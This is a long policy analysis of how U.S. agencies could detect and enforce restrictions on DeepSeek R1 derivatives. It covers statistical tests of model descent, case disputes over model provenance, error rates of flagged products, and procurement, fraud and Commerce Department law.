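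The idea comes from software, where suppliers list a program's components so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. CycloneDX, one common format for these lists, has accepted machine-learning models as components since 2023, and its "pedigree" section can record a component's ancestors. A full entry for the claims tool would list the quantised model, the fine-tune it came from, and R1, with the publisher and licence of each.

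A bill of materials can also include a hash for each file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so an agency could identify an exact copy of R1, even if renamed, by comparing the hash of the supplier's file with that of DeepSeek's published file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this comparison would not identify the claims model.

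Developers can digitally sign a file, which shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature would protect the agency against a tampered download, but it wouldn't confirm that the publisher had correctly identified the parent models.

The supplier writes the bill of materials, so it has the same weakness as the model card, although a contract backs it. It could still show when the supplier doesn't know a model's parent. Under NTIA's 2021 guidance on software bills of materials, authors should distinguish a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies they don't know. An AI bill of materials should likewise distinguish a model trained from scratch from one whose parent is unknown, since both can appear as an empty field on Hugging Face. An agency could then concentrate its checks on models with unknown parents.

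### The disclosure proposal

In the week the committees reported, Reuters revealed that the Trump administration was considering a rule for companies that don't sell to the government. The Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making American companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, whose story ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

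The plan was meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Reuters called it a "name and shame" campaign. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed it as an important step in managing the risks.

Such a rule would reach private companies that no purchasing ban covers, and it would cost far less than removing a model. But it would still rely on each company to know which models it runs and to describe them fairly. Airbnb's response to Reuters shows how much latitude companies have in that description. It said its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", with only a limited number of Chinese ones. That can be true of a company whose customised Qwen answers 80,000 conversations a day, depending on whether one counts models, requests or computing.

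The rule would also need to define whether a derivative of a Chinese model counts as Chinese. If it covered only models "made by" a Chinese company, Cursor could argue that it had made Composer 2 itself. Because the rule is meant to embarrass companies, they would have a motive to prefer the narrower reading or to avoid looking closely at where a model came from. A disclosure rule meant only to inform buyers would give them less reason to do so.

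### How Cursor's base model came to light

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released Composer 2 in March 2026. It said the model performed on par with leading American systems at a lower cost, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The announcement did not mention Kimi, the base model. Within a day or so, an outside developer found a model identifier containing Kimi's name and posted it online. The company then confirmed the base, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake.

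Moonshot requires large commercial users to display Kimi's name, which should have been a second safeguard because Cursor's revenue was well above the limit. But Moonshot said publicly that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. By that account, Cursor had not wronged Moonshot, but Cursor's customers had still not learned which model they were using. Licence notice requirements protect the developer's interests, and the developer can waive them or replace them with a private contract.

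Cursor could have changed the identifier before release, and a company determined to hide its base model would surely have done so. Discoveries like this one will therefore tend to expose more careless companies than deceitful ones. The case is also fairly strong evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, because Cursor did not name the base model even though it had a well-known product, a lawful arrangement and, at the time, no ban to evade.

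### Naver Cloud and the Qwen encoder

The South Korean case concerned a vision encoder, the part of a model that turns images into numbers the language model can work with. In August 2025 the country's science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national AI model that did not depend on foreign ones. One team was Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, whose entry used a vision encoder to process images as well as text.

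In early January 2026, people who had examined the published weights of Naver Cloud's model reported that its encoder was almost identical to the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver Cloud acknowledged using the Qwen encoder but argued that it had developed the core language model itself and that adopting a proven outside encoder was an ordinary engineering choice.

The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud on 15 January, along with another team, NC AI. Naver Cloud's overall score was high enough to advance, but the ministry decided that its model failed the independence requirement. Teams could use open-source technology, but the ministry expected them at least to start from freshly initialised weights and do the training themselves. Naver Cloud had used Qwen's trained weights for its encoder.

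If a form had a single space for "base model", Naver Cloud could truthfully have written that it trained its language model from scratch, leaving out the Qwen encoder. A useful declaration has to cover every component with trained weights, and the rule has to specify in advance which of them matter. For instance, the encoder might have passed as an "incidental" component under the American purchasing clause that GSA proposed in June.

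Naver Cloud's self-declaration was also easier to check than Cursor's. Naver Cloud and Alibaba both published their weights, so anyone with the skill could compare the two encoders. Cursor has not published Composer 2's weights, so a customer who doubted its account of the model could examine only the model's answers.

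## Testing whether one model descends from another

When a supplier's records are missing or doubtful, an examiner can compare the models themselves, using their weights if both sets are available and their answers if not.

Two models can be alike without being related, because developers train on much of the same text and copy each other's designs. Researchers therefore use a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is usually that the developers trained the two models independently, and the p-value is the probability that independent models would look at least as similar as these two. A p-value of 0.001 means that about one independent pair in a thousand would look this similar by chance. The probability that the accused company is innocent is a different number, and it can be much higher when an agency tests thousands of products.

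### Comparing weights

A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing thousands of hidden units that respond to different patterns in the text. Each unit has its own row of weights. The developer fills these rows with random numbers before training, and those numbers heavily influence which patterns each unit responds to after training. Unit 7 might respond to dates in one model and to French verbs in another, even if both developers used the same training data. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's trained weights, so its unit 7 responds to roughly the same patterns as the parent's and has similar weights.

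Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this difference. It compares the same weight matrix from the same block in two models, A and B, and works as follows:

1. Measure how similar each row in A is to each row in B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of rows that gives the highest total similarity. Let π(i) be the row of B that is paired with row i of A.
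3. Calculate the rank correlation between this pairing and the original order, where h is the number of rows:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h × (h² − 1))

4. Convert r to a p-value by comparing the following number with a standard t-distribution that has h − 2 degrees of freedom:

t = r × √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

r is 1 if every row pairs with its counterpart, and close to 0 if the models are independent, because the pairing is then a random shuffle. With only five rows, a pairing in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 gives a sum of 2 and an r of 0.9, but this is weak evidence because a random shuffle of five rows can do as well. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 11,008 hidden units in each block, and at that size even an r of 0.1 gives a t of about 10.5 and a p-value below 10^−25. The test then combines the p-values from all 32 blocks.

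These p-values are exact, whatever the training data, if the starting weights were random and the training method treated all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. These assumptions need to hold for only one of the two models, so a developer that knows how it trained its own model does not have to trust the other company's account. A high p-value is less informative, because it shows only that the test found no connection.

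Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the 7-billion-weight Llama architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related according to public documentation. All 69 had extremely small p-values, many of them below 10^−308, which is roughly the smallest number ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. When the researchers compared Llama 2 with four independently trained models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The test also connected Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

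The connection was still detectable after heavy fine-tuning. One of the related models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of the original amount. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model once the added training reaches a third of the original, so a model can be legally new while its descent is still easy to detect.

Raw similarity scores were much less reliable. Earlier researchers had found that the raw distance between two models' weights was sometimes larger for related pairs than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues made this distance useful by adding a baseline. They shuffled one model's units 99 times, recalculated the distance each time, and checked whether the real distance was smaller than all the shuffled ones. Comparing outputs without such a baseline failed because Code Llama's outputs differed more from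 those of its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models' outputs differed from each other.

The exact test requires two models of the same shape, which rules out most pruned models, because pruning removes layers or hidden units. For these, the researchers feed the same text into both models and match the hidden units twice, each time using a different signal from the units. If the models are related, the two matchings should agree even when a unit has moved to a different position. The result is not an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The researchers identified which blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, and found that the units Meta kept, 8,192 out of 14,336 in the first block, came from throughout the original layer.

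The same approach can test individual parts of a model. StripedHyena has a different architecture from Mistral's 7-billion-weight model, but the two turned out to share an embedding layer and some attention weights. A dispute like the one over Naver Cloud's vision encoder needs this kind of test, because the rest of the model may be original.

Zhu and colleagues report no results for averaged merges. A merge of two R1 fine-tunes consists of R1's weights plus an average of the changes each fine-tune made, so the order of the units should survive and the test should work. This prediction comes from the arithmetic, and someone would need to check it before an agency relied on it.

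### Siblings and students

A tiny p-value shows that two models share a source of weights, but not that one descends from the other. Both could be fine-tunes of the same base. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

Many models share a base, so two models can be related without one descending from the other. Suppose an agency restricts DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and a software firm sells hospitals its own fine-tune of the Llama model it was built on. A test that compares the two models' weights would almost certainly find them related, even though the firm has never used anything from DeepSeek. To avoid a false accusation, the agency would have to subtract Llama's weights from both models and compare only the changes that DeepSeek and the firm made.

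The test also can't detect distillation, because its null hypothesis concerns the random starting weights, which a student model does not take from its teacher. It treats the two models as independent, however many of the teacher's answers the developer trained the student on. It would identify the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 as relatives of Llama or Qwen and find no link to R1. If a rule counts distillation as descent, a weight comparison can't enforce that part of it.

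### Comparing answers with a baseline

When the suspect model's weights are private, the examiner has to rely on its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, observe that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative should often choose the same next word as its parent. Their null hypothesis, unlike that of Zhu and colleagues, is that the suspect agrees with the candidate parent no more than it agrees with some unrelated model.

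The examiner sends the same T random prompts to the suspect and the candidate parent, avoiding prompts that nearly every model would finish the same way, such as "To be or not to". For each prompt, only the first token of the answer counts. The agreement rate is

μ = (number of prompts with the same first token) / T

The examiner then measures the suspect's agreement with several control models, which should resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but have no part in the suspect's ancestry. For a control with agreement rate μ_c, the usual z-test gives

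z = (μ − μ_c) / √(2 × m × (1 − m) / T)

where m is the average of the two rates. Suppose the suspect matches the candidate on 60% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 50%. Then z is about 4.5, and the p-value is about 0.000004. If the candidate's rate were 55%, z would be about 2.2 and the p-value about 0.013.

Each comparison adds another chance of a fluke, so the researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 10, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The examiner names a parent only if the candidate passes all ten comparisons.

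On two collections with more than 600 models between them, the method found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. Precision was close to 100% when the examiner started with one suspected parent instead of searching for the closest model. But the models tested had 30 million to 4 billion weights, and R1 has 671 billion.

Testing with more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false positives. On the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the z-test detects very small differences in agreement, some of which come from shared training data or a shared specialty rather than descent. For example, two medical models developed independently can agree with each other more than either does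 with a general chatbot.

The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues picked only four controls at random from the varied collection, precision fell below 10%. An agency that compared one coding model with another and used general chatbots as controls could get similarly unreliable results. A company facing a penalty should therefore be able to see which controls the examiner used and propose others.

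Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, use constructed prompts instead of random ones. For each prompt, they choose two words and adjust the wording until the base model is slightly more likely to produce one than the other. An unrelated model would share hundreds of these arbitrary leanings only by chance, but a derivative may keep them. They tested the method, LLMPrint, on variants of five base models, including 463 with further training and 230 quantised ones, and report high detection rates with a false positive rate close to zero. Most of the derivatives it missed had also lost a lot of general ability.

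### Traces of the training order

Most query tests can mistake shared training data for shared descent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by checking for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than older ones, and later training doesn't completely erase this pattern.

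The original developer samples its training examples and records the order in which its model was trained on them. It then measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one and checks whether examples from later in training tend to have higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an independent model's probabilities could match that order only by chance, even if it was trained on exactly the same documents, so the p-values are exact. Some sentences are easier than others for every model to predict, and dividing by the probabilities from an unrelated reference model removes much of this noise.

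The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. Reaching a p-value of 10^−8 takes about 3,100 examples at a correlation of 0.1 and about 310,000 at 0.01. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 fine-tunes of the open models Pythia and OLMo, including some made by averaging several fine-tunes, and all but six gave p-values of 10^−8 or less. The test also showed that a widely used Pythia model, publicly recorded as trained on a dataset without duplicates, was almost certainly trained on the version with them.

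The test's main limitation is that it requires knowing the order in which the original developer's model saw its training data. OpenAI or Anthropic could use it to check whether a rival had copied one of its models' weights. DHS would need DeepSeek's cooperation to use the test to enforce the DeepSeek order, and DeepSeek has little reason to cooperate.

### Shared mistakes and likely words

*STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by looking for unusual mistakes that both make. Historians use a similar method to work out which manuscripts were copied from which, and the test is named after the family trees they draw.

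Stemma starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and rotates the answer options so that a model's preference for "A" or "B" doesn't affect the result. It keeps the questions on which the source model gives the same wrong answer in most rotations but an unrelated model usually answers differently. The examiner then asks the suspect model the best 40, each in four rotations, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source's.

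In one comparison, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched the parent on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected 93.5% in a set that included models running with added instructions, document retrieval and different sampling settings, all of which commercial products use.

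The other query tests did much worse under the same conditions. The method of Nikolić and colleagues detected only 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, largely because many suspects received their prompts in a chat format that the source model had not used. When every model received plain prompts, the best of the other tests reached 81.6%, compared with 89.8% for Stemma. Zhang and colleagues ran LLMPrint in a reduced form to save compute, so its low score is weak evidence about the full method.

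*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models' 20 most likely next tokens, instead of only the top one, on 250 prompts such as the beginning of a sentence about a capital city. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two. If the lists share eight tokens, the score is 8 ÷ 32, or 0.25.

Shared training data can make separately trained models look related. On average, unrelated models scored 0.22 and fine-tunes scored 0.39 against their documented bases, but Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data and no weights, scored 0.48. After Wu and colleagues corrected for overlap that comes from the models' vocabularies, the Pythia models still scored slightly higher than the fine-tunes, at 0.35 against 0.33. A threshold low enough to catch the fine-tunes would therefore have flagged the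 Pythia models too.

TokenPrint is more useful for narrowing a search. For five models distilled from R1, it ranked the true base in the top two of 33 candidates every time, but first only once.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether students resemble their teacher. They sent the prompts to DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, and measured how often 13 smaller models agreed with V3's most common first token. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B agreed 86% of the time, slightly more than any of the R1 students. As a group, the students were not clearly distinguishable from the other models (p = 0.13). Distillation did leave a trace in the Llama student, which agreed with V3 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the Llama model without DeepSeek's training. An examiner who knew the student's base might detect such a shift, but it would be hard to see in a product of unknown origin.

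### Models with several ancestors

Most of these methods look for a single parent, but a model made by merging or successive fine-tuning has several ancestors. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a list of possible ancestors. They start with a pool of candidates and test whether any is significantly closer to the suspect than the pool as a whole. If so, they move the closest candidate to the list and repeat the test until the remaining candidates are statistically indistinguishable.

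When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. The ancestors came from chains of derivation, such as a parent and a grandparent, so the result isn't direct evidence about merges.

Given enough prompts, the method guarantees at least a 95% chance that the list includes every true ancestor in the pool. This protects an auditor against missing an ancestor, but it gives the developers on the list much less protection, because it doesn't limit how often an unrelated model appears there. Qiu and colleagues describe provenance tools as a first screening before more expensive checks, and this method suits that role.

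The table compares the tests. Their detection figures come from different collections of models, so they don't give a fair ranking.

| Test | Access needed | Models tested | Detection | False positives | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row matching, Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | 21 Llama-type models in the main test | All 69 related pairs | Set by the chosen p-value in the exact version | Treats distilled models as independent; can't tell parent from sibling |
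| Agreement with controls, Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from all models | Over 600, up to 4 billion weights | 80–90% | 5–10% of named parents were wrong | Shared data or poor controls mislead it; designed for light changes such as fine-tuning |
| LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues | Base model's weights; suspect's answers | 5 bases, about 700 variants | "High" | Near zero | Covers further training and quantisation; expensive to set up |
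| Training order, Kuditipudi and colleagues | Original training order; suspect's word probabilities, or estimates of them | About 40 fine-tunes | p ≤ 10^−8 in all but six | Set by the chosen p-value | Developer must supply the order; may need millions of tokens |
| Stemma, Zhang and colleagues | Source's word probabilities; suspect's answers | 56 models, 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% | Its "distilled" models share the source's weights, so it doesn't test for a teacher |
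| TokenPrint, Wu and colleagues | Each model's likeliest next words | 32 models in the main set | True base in top two for 5 of 5 | No fixed threshold | Same-data models look like fine-tunes; can't reliably pick out students |
| Provenance sets, Qiu and colleagues | Answers from all models | 455, up to 3 billion weights | Both ancestors in 96% of lists | No guaranteed limit | Depends on the similarity measure and the candidate pool |

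None of these tests can reliably show that one model learned from another's answers. The strongest public evidence of distillation has come from companies' own account records, as in Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese developers.

### How many accusations would be right

The probability that a flagged product is a derivative depends on both the test's error rates and how common derivatives are among the products an agency tests.

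Suppose an agency tests 10,000 products, of which 5% are derivatives of a restricted model. The test detects 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other products. It therefore flags 475 of the 500 derivatives and 95 of the other 9,500 products, so 83% of its 570 flags are correct. If only 0.5% of the products are derivatives, the same test produces about 147 flags, and about two thirds of them are wrong.

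| Share of products that are derivatives | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |

The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

Here the ratio is 95, so a flag is more likely right than wrong only if more than about one product in 96 is a derivative. Stemma's published rates give similar results, with 82% of flags right if 5% of products are derivatives and 31% right if 0.5% are. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report can't be applied to the products an agency buys, because derivatives made up 383 of the 531 models in their larger collection and would probably be much rarer among those products.

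Nobody knows how common derivatives of restricted models are among federal suppliers. They should be more common where there is some reason for suspicion, such as a DeepSeek identifier in a product's files, than in a sweep of everything an agency owns. The same positive test result is therefore stronger evidence in a targeted investigation than in mass screening.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also hard to establish. Stemma's figure comes from 672 unrelated pairs, so it allows at most six false positives, and many of the pairs share models. The researchers also chose the 1% threshold using the same scores they were evaluating, whereas an agency would have to fix its threshold in advance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 independent trials on unrelated models with no false positives.

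Testing each product against several restricted models raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 restricted models and a 1% false-positive rate for each, about 18% of products that descend from none of them would get at least one flag if the errors were independent. Corrections like the one Nikolić and colleagues use can lower this share, but the tests then miss more derivatives.

A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. At a prevalence of 0.5%, retesting the 147 flagged products with an equally accurate, independent test would leave about 46 flags, 98% of them correct. Two query tests are unlikely to be independent, because shared training data could cause the same errors in both. Comparing weights would be a better second step. With a p-value threshold of one in a million, it would produce an average of about 0.01 chance false positives among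 9,950 innocent products. The hospital firm with the Llama fine-tune would still be flagged, because its model really is related to DeepSeek's, and repeating the test wouldn't help.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Two public disputes show how people use this kind of evidence. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had made the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

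The group measured how much the attention weights varied within each layer of the two models, then compared the patterns across layers. The group called the resulting correlation of 0.927 extraordinary. Readers also found Alibaba's copyright notices in some of Huawei's published code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed and trained Pangu itself on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had not further trained another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. A reply on the accusers' GitHub page, which Chinese media attributed to the Pangu team, reported correlations of around 0.85 for other pairs of models using the same method. Someone claiming to work on Pangu then alleged in an unsigned post that the team had relabelled other companies' models, but no outsider has publicly confirmed the allegation.

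The correlation is weak evidence without a proper baseline. It compares a few dozen numbers per model, one for each layer, which tend to change gradually with depth. Two models can therefore have similar curves and a high correlation without sharing any weights. Shuffling the layers wouldn't provide a fair baseline because layers, unlike hidden units, have a meaningful order. The copyright notices show that Huawei reused code, but this doesn't establish whether it reused weights.

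Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could have compared them more closely, row by row, which would have been far more informative. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the accusation, and the dispute faded without an agreed answer.

### Upstage's Solar Open and Z.ai's GLM

The second dispute ended within three days. Upstage, a South Korean company, was competing in the same national programme as Naver Cloud and had just released Solar Open, a model with about 100 billion weights. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of Sionic AI, another Korean company, publicly accused Upstage of deriving Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

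Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the normalisation weights of Solar Open and GLM. These weights are a very small set of numbers that rescale the signals passing between layers. He also pointed to traces of GLM in Solar Open's code.

A score of 0.99 sounds conclusive, but these weights are unusual. Developers normally start them all at 1, and they tend to stay positive. Suppose they have an average of a and a standard deviation of s in both models. Two completely independent sets then have a cosine similarity of about

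a² / (a² + s²)

If s is a tenth of a, this is 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99. The score is high mostly because the numbers are all positive and about the same size. If Ko had shuffled one model's weights and recalculated, as Zhu and colleagues did with their distance measure, the shuffled versions would probably have scored about 0.99 too.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session in Seoul on 2 January, where he showed training logs and versions of the model saved at different points in training. Upstage also pointed out that the correlation between the two sets of weights was close to zero. Correlation, unlike cosine similarity, subtracts the average first. Ko apologised the next day for publishing without enough checking. On 15 January the science ministry let Upstage through to the next stage, in the same review that eliminated Naver Cloud.

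As far as the evidence shows, Ko's accusation was wrong. The dispute could be resolved quickly because he had published his method and Upstage had kept its records. If a government agency had relied on a secret test, Upstage would not have known which calculation to challenge.

### The proof a penalty would need

Barring a supplier from federal contracts or winning a civil fraud case under American law generally requires a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In mass screening where 0.5% of models are derivatives, a single flag from the test in the example above would not meet even the lower standard, because it would be right only 32% of the time.

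Zhang and colleagues also warn that nobody should use Stemma as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and Wu and colleagues say that TokenPrint is not standalone proof of a model's training history. A flag from either seems enough reason to ask a supplier questions, but not to exclude it.

It would be reasonable to require a comparison of weights before an agency excludes a model, with the method and threshold fixed in advance and a correction for the number of restricted models. The examiner should also compare the suspect with the restricted model's ancestors and siblings, so that a lawful Llama fine-tune isn't mistaken for a DeepSeek derivative. An agency can't do any of this with only the model's answers, but it could include a right to inspect the weights in its contracts. If the supplier is worried about losing trade secrets, the inspection could take place on its premises,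 or an independent laboratory could do it.

A criminal case would need more than a smaller p-value, because even perfect proof that a product contains R1 doesn't show that the seller knew it. If the charge concerned distillation, the prosecutor would need evidence from outside the model, such as account records, internal messages or the training data.

The supplier also needs a real chance to reply. Upstage could reply in a day because it had trained its own model and kept the intermediate versions. A small software company that bought or downloaded a finished model has no training logs to show. If a rule required accused companies to prove their models' independence, the small company could lose its contract over a false positive.

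## Who enforces the restriction and against whom

Proof that a product contains R1 matters only if an official has power over someone who bought, sold or hosts the product, or who made R1. In the United States, a different law applies to each of these groups. Congress wrote most of these laws with equipment or ordinary software in mind, and some are poorly suited to open weights.

### Agencies

Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the interagency council must complete a supply-chain risk assessment before DHS can issue an order like the one against DeepSeek. The company then gets 30 days to object. According to Bot Mutiny, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin sent a copy of the DeepSeek order to the director of the White House budget office. Nobody fines an agency that overlooks a product, so compliance depends mostly on the budget office, the agency's inspector general and Congress.

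Under *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, an agency can seek a partial exception, either for one class of purchases or only until it can practicably comply. Extra time would suit a model embedded in a larger system, which DoorDash thought could take up to six months to replace. But the request has to identify the product, so an agency can't seek an exception for a derivative it hasn't found.

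### Contractors

Contractors' duties come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. Clause 52.204-30, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), forbids contractors from providing a prohibited product or using one in performing the contract.

National Law Review stresses that "use" means use in performing that particular contract. A company can therefore run R1 in its marketing department while selling an agency something unrelated. But if its programmers write the agency's software with an assistant built on R1, they are using the assistant to perform the contract, even though the finished software contains no model. The clause may therefore cover the assistant whether or not the software counts as a derivative.

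The clause may also close a gap in the DeepSeek order, which mentions third-party products in its removal duty but not in its purchasing ban. The clause covers both exclusion and removal orders, so a contracting officer could argue that R1 1776 is prohibited under either. The contractor could answer that the removal duty applies only to products already on agency systems, and the question remains unsettled.

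A contractor with the clause in its contract has to do the following:

1. Search SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, for new orders at least every three months.
2. Make a reasonable inquiry into its own records if a new order could affect its supply chain. The clause sets no deadline for this.
3. Report any prohibited product within three business days of identifying it, giving the contract number, the product, the restricted source, the vendor and the model number.
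4. Explain, within ten business days of that report, what it did to keep the product out and what it will do in future.
5. Put the same terms into its subcontracts, including those for commercial products. Subcontractors are exempt only from the quarterly search.

These deadlines allow more time than they seem to. If the DeepSeek order entered the database when DHS published it on 20 October, a contractor that searched on 1 October and again on 1 January would have complied but learned of the order ten weeks late. An order issued after the government invited bids also doesn't prohibit anything under the contract until the agency amends the invitation or modifies the contract. Under the rewritten rules, the contracting officer has up to six months to modify a contract after the agency decides to, or longer if the officer records the reason. The duty to check and report applies in the meantime.

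The duties also apply only to parties to the contracts. A software company can bind the firm that sells it a claims model, but it has no subcontract with a stranger whose fine-tune it downloaded from Hugging Face, so the stranger has no duty to report that the fine-tune came from R1.

The DeepSeek order does not apply to every contractor. By default, DHS orders apply to civilian agencies' contracts and Pentagon orders to defence contracts, but purchasing schedules shared by many agencies carry both. According to the Federal Register (2023), the clause went into solicitations issued from 4 December 2023. Among existing contracts, contracting officers had to add it only to those for indefinite delivery, so some older contracts may lack it.

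A contractor that wants an exception has to go through the contracting officer, explaining what the product is and why the contractor needs it. The officer can decline to pursue a waiver or choose a competitor that doesn't need a waiver.

The government is also changing the clause. DHS has adopted a version of the rewritten rules that consolidates several security clauses. A June 2026 proposal would go further by setting a standard 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026). A contractor that found R1 in a product on a Friday evening would have to report it by Monday evening rather than Wednesday.

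### False certification

An agency can end the contract of a company that violates clause 52.204-30, and can suspend or debar the company, which shuts it out of federal contracting generally. The clause contains no fines. The largest financial risk comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

A bidder certifies compliance by submitting an offer, and if the certification is false, its later invoices may count as false claims. The law allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 per claim at 2025 rates. Suppose a company bills an agency $50,000 a month for a year for a tool that secretly contains R1. If a court treated the whole $600,000 as the loss, the company would owe $1.8 million, plus about $172,000 to $343,000 in penalties for the 12 invoices. If the tool worked well, the company would argue that the agency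 had lost little or nothing, but the company could still owe the penalties.

The government must show that the company acted "knowingly", which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard but not an honest mistake. A supplier whose records contain no mention of DeepSeek should be safe, but one whose manager saw a DeepSeek identifier in a model's files and told the engineers to stop looking would not be.

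The order's vague wording is only a partial defence. In a 2023 case about the supermarket chain SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what the defendant believed at the time, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. A company that thought "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covered its product couldn't escape liability because its lawyers later found a narrower reading. The false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knew about the model and kept paying, the case against the company would be much weaker.

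The act also rewards people who bring cases on the government's behalf, usually with 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards could matter more for derivatives than any statistical test, because the engineer who downloaded the base model knows where it came from. A company may face double rather than triple damages if it gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning it and before any case has begun. The three-day report to a contracting officer alone doesn't meet this condition, because it goes to a different official.

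The Justice Department has already used the False Claims Act against companies that sold insecure technology. In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with software vulnerabilities. The government argued that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. A case over a derivative could proceed the same way, without evidence that the model had leaked or sabotaged anything.

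### Cloud providers and model hubs

No federal order now requires Amazon to stop offering R1, or Hugging Face to stop distributing it. The most likely authority for such an order is a Commerce Department power that dates from a 2019 executive order. Commerce can prohibit transactions that it finds pose an undue or unacceptable risk, if they involve information technology designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. Transactions include importing, installing and using a product. Commerce makes an initial finding, lets the parties respond and issues a final decision. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

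In June 2024 Commerce used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It banned Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans and banned other companies from reselling the software or building it into their own products. Customers faced no penalty for continuing to use copies they already had. A similar decision on R1 could explicitly cover anyone who sells, hosts or integrates it, which would make its scope clearer than the DHS order's. But Kaspersky's customers also lost their updates, without which antivirus software quickly becomes useless, whereas R1 would keep working without updates.

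The 2019 order rests on an emergency-powers law that doesn't let the president regulate trade in "informational materials". Two federal courts relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is still unclear whether a file of weights is informational material. Congress can avoid the problem by passing a separate statute, as it did in 2024, when it set penalties for app stores and hosting companies of up to $5,000 per American TikTok user.

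The White House has considered making hosts responsible for Chinese models without banning the models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a proposed 2025 executive order that would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. The administration's AI framework of August 2026 instead leaves open models alone once their developers release them. The dispute has continued, and according to Lawfare, more than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

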